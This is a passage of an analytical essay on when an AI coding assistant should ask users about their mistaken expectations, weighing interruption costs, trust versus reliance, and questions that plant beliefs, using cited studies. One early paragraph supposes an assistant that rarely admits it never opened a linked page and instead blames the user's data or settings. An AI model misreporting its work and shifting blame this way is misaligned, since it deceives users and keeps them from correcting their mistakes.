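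The frequency $h$ cancels out because she loses less time per task to a rarer harm but takes longer to learn from it. With $L = 10$ and $c = 0.5$, she loses 20 minutes in total whether the mistake causes trouble in every task or only one in ten.

This holds only if she keeps using the assistant. Over her first ten tasks, she would lose about 20 minutes to the frequent harm and 8 to the rare one, so the rare harm is a smaller problem for someone who will soon leave. If she will use the assistant for years, the seriousness of the problem depends on the size of the harm and the chance that she learns from it.

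That chance depends partly on the assistant. Suppose a mistaken user notices half of the bad scripts and asks what went wrong. If the assistant always admits that it never opened the page, and she believes it, $c$ is 0.5. If it admits this only one time in five and otherwise blames her data or settings, $c$ is 0.1. With 20% of new users mistaken, acting on the default wastes 4 minutes per new user with the honest assistant and 20 with the other. Showing everyone a six-minute notice would therefore take more time than it saves with the honest assistant, but much less than it saves with the other.

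## What a probe costs and whether the answer can be trusted

The longer a mistake would last, the more it is worth asking about early, provided that the question is little trouble for the user and she answers truthfully. The link example counted only the minute it takes to read a question and type a reply, but a question can also interrupt the user, annoy her, lower her trust in the assistant or drive her away.

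An interruption can easily delay a user for longer than it takes her to reply. If the programmer hands over a long job and goes into a meeting, and the assistant stops after ten seconds to ask what she expected it to do with her link, she comes back to find the question waiting and the script unwritten. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption* describes tools that estimate how disruptive it would be to interrupt someone, using her computer activity, the sights and sounds around her, and her online calendar. A coding assistant usually has only the user's messages to base such an estimate on.

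Steyvers, Mayer and Ayoub warn in *A Cognitive Framework for Timely AI Communication* that people can disengage from an AI system that offers help too often or when they don't need it. Suppose one newcomer in a hundred gives up on the coding assistant because of its question, and would otherwise have saved five hours by using it. That adds an average of three minutes per newcomer to the time lost by asking, more than the 2.8 minutes that a true answer was worth with a six-minute notice and a persistence of 0.5. A designer who only measured how quickly people reply would miss this loss.

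### Three questions in a row

The computer scientists Fleming and Cohen use a framework for deciding whether to ask a question that considers whether the user knows the answer, is willing to give it, and would understand the question. Jung, in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, builds on models by Fleming and another researcher, Cheng, which weigh the quality of the decision after asking against how much asking bothers people.

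Bother can build up when questions come close together, and fade when they don't. A simple stand-in for such a cost, rather than Fleming and Cohen's own equation, is

$$q = q_0\left(1 + k\sum_i \beta^{a_i}\right).$$

Here $q_0$ is how much a question bothers someone who hasn't answered any others recently, and $a_i$ is the number of days since earlier question $i$. $\beta$ is the share of a question's bother that remains after one day, and $k$ sets how much the remaining bother adds to that of the next question. The table uses invented values of $q_0 = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$.

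| Minutes per question | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All within a few minutes | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| One day apart | 1 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 3.63 |
| One week apart | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.01 |

When the questions are a day apart, half the bother of the second and a quarter of the bother of the first remain when the third arrives. This remaining bother adds 0.375 minutes to the burden of the third question.

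This is enough to reverse an earlier result. With three unrelated mistakes to check for, asking first came to 5.9 minutes per user, slightly less than the 6 minutes for telling everyone. If the assistant asks the questions one after another and the bother builds up, the total rises to 7.4 minutes. The assistant could stop at the first wrong answer, because a single notice corrects all three mistakes, but the average would still be 6.4 minutes. It could also spread the questions over three weeks, but then users would keep some of their mistakes for longer.

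Questions about the task also add to the bother. If the assistant has just asked which version of the library the programmer uses and which date format she wants, a question about what she expected of the link is the third in a row and counts as two minutes of bother. That is below the limit of 2.8 minutes, but after four recent questions it would count as three.

The same question also bothers some people more than others. Hui, Gustafson and colleagues argue that assistants built on decision theory need a model of how different users perceive an interaction. Jung applied the approach to hospital emergency rooms and added two factors, each person's lack of expertise and how critical the task is. A programmer whose website is down has less patience for a question about links than one who is trying out a new library, even if each would take ten seconds to answer.

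An agent that ignores these costs will ask too many questions. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tests web agents that ask about a user's preferences now to do better on later tasks. When the researchers removed the cost of asking from the agent's calculation, it asked 1.79 times as many questions. It did slightly better on the tasks, but its score after subtracting the cost of the questions fell by 0.257, about half of its advantage over an agent that never asked.

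### When people welcome questions

Some questions are hardly a burden. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half received an assistant's recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and then received a recommendation that followed their answers. Each person made three decisions, and two of the recommendations broke a requirement that the person could see. For example, one lock would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it within one.

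| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Seconds spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Seconds spent evaluating it | 81.0 | 60.4 |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% of the participants who answered questions agreed that answering them took extra effort. The recommendations also suited them better, because the assistant picked options at random for the people it didn't ask. Participants asked for a change based on their own preferences after 11% of recommendations made with questions and 19% of those made without.

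But people who had answered questions also accepted more faulty recommendations. They spent about 46 seconds less on each recommendation, not counting the time they spent answering. If one recommendation in five were faulty and each extra mistake wasted about half an hour of the user's time, the mistakes would cancel that saving. A bad script can easily waste that much of a programmer's time.

These results are for two questions that the researchers selected by rating three candidates for each part of a decision and keeping the best. Zheng and colleagues cite research on web search in which good clarifying questions helped people explore a subject and poor ones hindered them. The researchers also paid participants to finish, so the experiment can't show whether questions make people leave.

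The experiment's questions were about the task, so it gives a designer some evidence about the burden of asking, but none about the value of learning what a user expects of the agent. Questions about the agent might be less welcome, because the user may not see what her answer changes. Someone who says she wants to install the lock herself can see the effect of her answer in the recommendation, but if the programmer tells the assistant that she knows it can't open links, her script may be exactly the same as if it hadn't asked.

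### A robot that asks for help

A question can also affect how competent an agent seems. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied this with a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. On each attempt, the robot either reached for the object or asked its human supervisor to pick it up by remote control. The supervisor could also step in when she thought the robot was about to fail. Without help, the robot succeeded with 97% of the objects that were easy to reach and 75% of those with obstacles in front of them.

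The researchers used data from 33 people, each of whom supervised 71 attempts. They treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and used the times when people stepped in to estimate how it changed. On hard objects, a request for help moved a supervisor from low trust to high with a probability of 0.13, and it didn't lower high trust. On easy objects, requests for help didn't change trust.

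The uncertainty in the estimate of 0.13 was 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. The estimates for easy objects are also uncertain, because the robot asked for help with only about four of them per person. Succeeding raised trust far more than asking for help did. When the robot picked up a hard object by itself, low trust became high with a probability of 0.64, although this estimate was also uncertain.

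The researchers then calculated the best policy for the robot. The robot should never ask for help with easy objects, and should ask for help with a hard one unless the probability of the supervisor having high trust was above about 0.73. In a second experiment, with usable data from 18 people, this policy earned a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust and so never asked for help.

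The robot could have scored higher by asking even if its requests did nothing for trust. It got 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure, and got 1 for asking and 0 if the supervisor stepped in. With a 75% success rate, an uninterrupted attempt at a hard object was worth 1.25 points on average. Supervisors let the robot go ahead 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low, so an attempt was worth about 1.2 points with high trust and 0.5 with low trust, while asking was worth 1 point either way. On these figures alone, the robot should ask whenever the probability of high trust is below about 0.73, which is the threshold the researchers found. The higher scores therefore support asking someone who would probably take over anyway, but they are weak evidence that asking repairs trust.

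Supervisors could also see the obstacles on their screens, so they knew why the robot might need help. The programmer can't tell why the assistant is asking what she expected. If there is no obvious reason for the question, she may decide that the assistant hasn't understood her request.

### Users with no settled view

Even a quick question is of little use if the user can't answer it. A programmer may paste in a link without thinking about whether the assistant will open it. If it then asks what she expected, she decides on the spot and might answer differently next week. Some chatbot users told Zhang and colleagues that they didn't know how memory worked. That answer is more useful than a guess, because an assistant can respond by explaining.

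Fleming and Cohen's three conditions give a rough estimate of how many mistaken users a question will detect. If 80% of mistaken users can say what they had assumed, 90% of those are willing to, and 90% of those understand the question, it will detect about 65% of mistaken users. In the earlier example with unreliable answers, the question had to detect more than 70% before asking was better than acting on the default.

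Some users may give the answer that seems polite, or claim they already knew about a limit to avoid looking naive. But people may be franker with an AI system than with a person. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, students said they avoided human experts for fear of seeming incompetent. Someone who would hide a mistaken belief from a colleague might admit it to a coding assistant.

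### What people say and what they do

People can answer a question about an agent honestly and still use it in ways their answer wouldn't predict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, what a person does with a particular piece of its advice. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily. One called it terrible at maths, while another said it was the only help available at two in the morning. A programmer with a deadline might likewise say truthfully that she doesn't trust the assistant's code, then run it without checking it.

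People's accounts of their own habits have a similar weakness. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 79% of participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when they worked with AI. But they opened the sources for fewer than half of the recommendations, and later said they had noticed the specific problem in only 45% of the faulty ones. When they noticed a problem, they still left the faulty part unchanged 24% of the time. They may be more careful at home, since mistakes in the experiment had no consequences for them.

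Asking people how much they trusted the assistant would also have missed the effect of the clarifying questions. People who answered those questions accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group, but the two groups' trust ratings didn't differ significantly.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people checking facts with an AI system's help. Their stated trust in the system correlated with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), and by that measure trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. But participants saw different versions of the system, and within the three groups for which the paper reports separate figures, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). In those groups, people who said they trusted the system more tended to follow its advice less, although the −0.17 could easily be due to chance.

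The results within each group matter more than the overall correlation to the designer of a coding assistant, because the assistant's users all have the same product. These results are odd enough to need replication, and the paper gives identical figures for two of the groups, which may be a mistake. Still, a designer who saw only the overall correlation could wrongly conclude that the users who express the most trust are the ones who need a warning.

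General questions seem especially unhelpful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, people's general tendency to trust didn't predict whether they would rely on AI assistance. So asking users on a welcome screen how much they trust AI probably won't show whether they will check a script against a web page.

Experience improves users' answers only if they can see how the agent has performed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with language models that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong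 model 48% of the time. These participants had little basis for judging the model, so if asked how reliable it was, they could have given little more than an impression.

Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A new user may therefore follow the assistant closely before she has formed an opinion she could report.

Mangalindan and colleagues found better agreement between words and behaviour. They estimated supervisors' trust from when the supervisors stepped in, and this estimate rose with the trust that supervisors reported in surveys. But those supervisors had watched the robot succeed and fail dozens of times and could see each result immediately, whereas the programmer has seen one script and doesn't yet know whether it works.

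The coding assistant should therefore treat the user's answer as evidence of what she believes, and her actions as evidence of how she will use the script. If she says she knows the assistant can't open links but then asks whether the code matches the page, the assistant should give more weight to her question.

### Questions that plant an expectation

The programmer may never have thought about memory before the assistant asks, "Do you expect me to remember this?" The question sounds neutral, but it suggests that the assistant might be able to remember. If she says yes and the assistant simply carries on, she can reasonably think it agreed. *Proactive Service Agents* allows for such effects by noting that a question can create a commitment, separate from the burden of answering it.

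Suppose 10% of new users expect an assistant without memory to remember their conversations, and the rest haven't considered it. If asking them about it leads one in ten of the rest to expect it too, the share of mistaken users rises from 10% to 19%. A designer who counts the answers will then conclude that nearly a fifth of new users arrive with this belief, when about half of them got it from the question.

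Zheng and colleagues' experiment offers indirect evidence that a question can make people assume too much, though it didn't measure what they expected of the assistant. Each decision had three parts, and the assistant asked about two of them. People accepted a faulty recommendation 60% of the time when the fault lay in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it lay in the remaining part. They pointed out the fault in 23% of cases when the assistant had asked about that part, and in 37% when it hadn't.

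The assistant had asked people how they wanted to install the lock, but had never claimed to check whether it would arrive on time. People may have thought the exchange had settled everything about installation, or they may have looked less critically at a paragraph that followed their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A programmer who has just answered a question about her link could similarly assume that the assistant has dealt with the link, whatever her answer was.

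To avoid this, the assistant can tell users "I won't remember this after our conversation ends" whatever they answer. Asking first is then worthwhile only if the answer helps with something else, such as deciding whether to explain the assistant's other limits.

### First contact or first need

An assistant can ask a new user what she expects before her first task, or wait until a task depends on the answer. Designers of phones and other platforms face a similar choice with permissions. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues) explains that some platforms ask for the user's consent when she installs an app, and others ask while the app is running.

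An early answer can help with every task that follows. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, the agent that asked with later tasks in mind did better than one that never asked, and its advantage was larger with users whose combinations of preferences were unfamiliar (0.531 versus 0.400 with other users). It didn't need a good forecast of those tasks, since its score hardly changed when it treated all types of future task as equally likely. But preferences can affect many kinds of task, whereas a belief about links matters only to people who use links.

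Suppose 40% of newcomers ever paste a link. As before, 20% are mistaken, the notice takes 6 minutes, the persistence is 0.5 and answers are true. If the assistant asks everyone at first contact, and saves the notice for mistaken users who later paste a link, the average time lost is 1.48 minutes per newcomer. Waiting for the first link before asking reduces this to 0.88 minutes, while never asking loses 1.6. A question in the middle of a task may be more of an interruption, but asking at first contact would be better only if each mid-task question used up more than 2.5 minutes.

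The later question is also easier to answer, because the programmer has just pasted the link and probably remembers why. On a welcome screen, she would have to imagine a situation that hasn't come up, and might answer with her general opinion of AI. Her belief could change before it matters. Welcome screens also tend to group several questions together, which makes each one more annoying than it would be alone.

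Waiting works for links because a link in a message is easy to spot, but a belief about memory can do harm before the assistant notices it. On Monday the programmer explains the structure of her project and keeps no notes because she thinks the assistant will remember. On Friday she asks it to "add the export function we discussed". Her request is the first sign that she expected it to remember, and the explanation is already gone. The assistant should have raised the subject on Monday, though it could have waited until she had told it something worth keeping.
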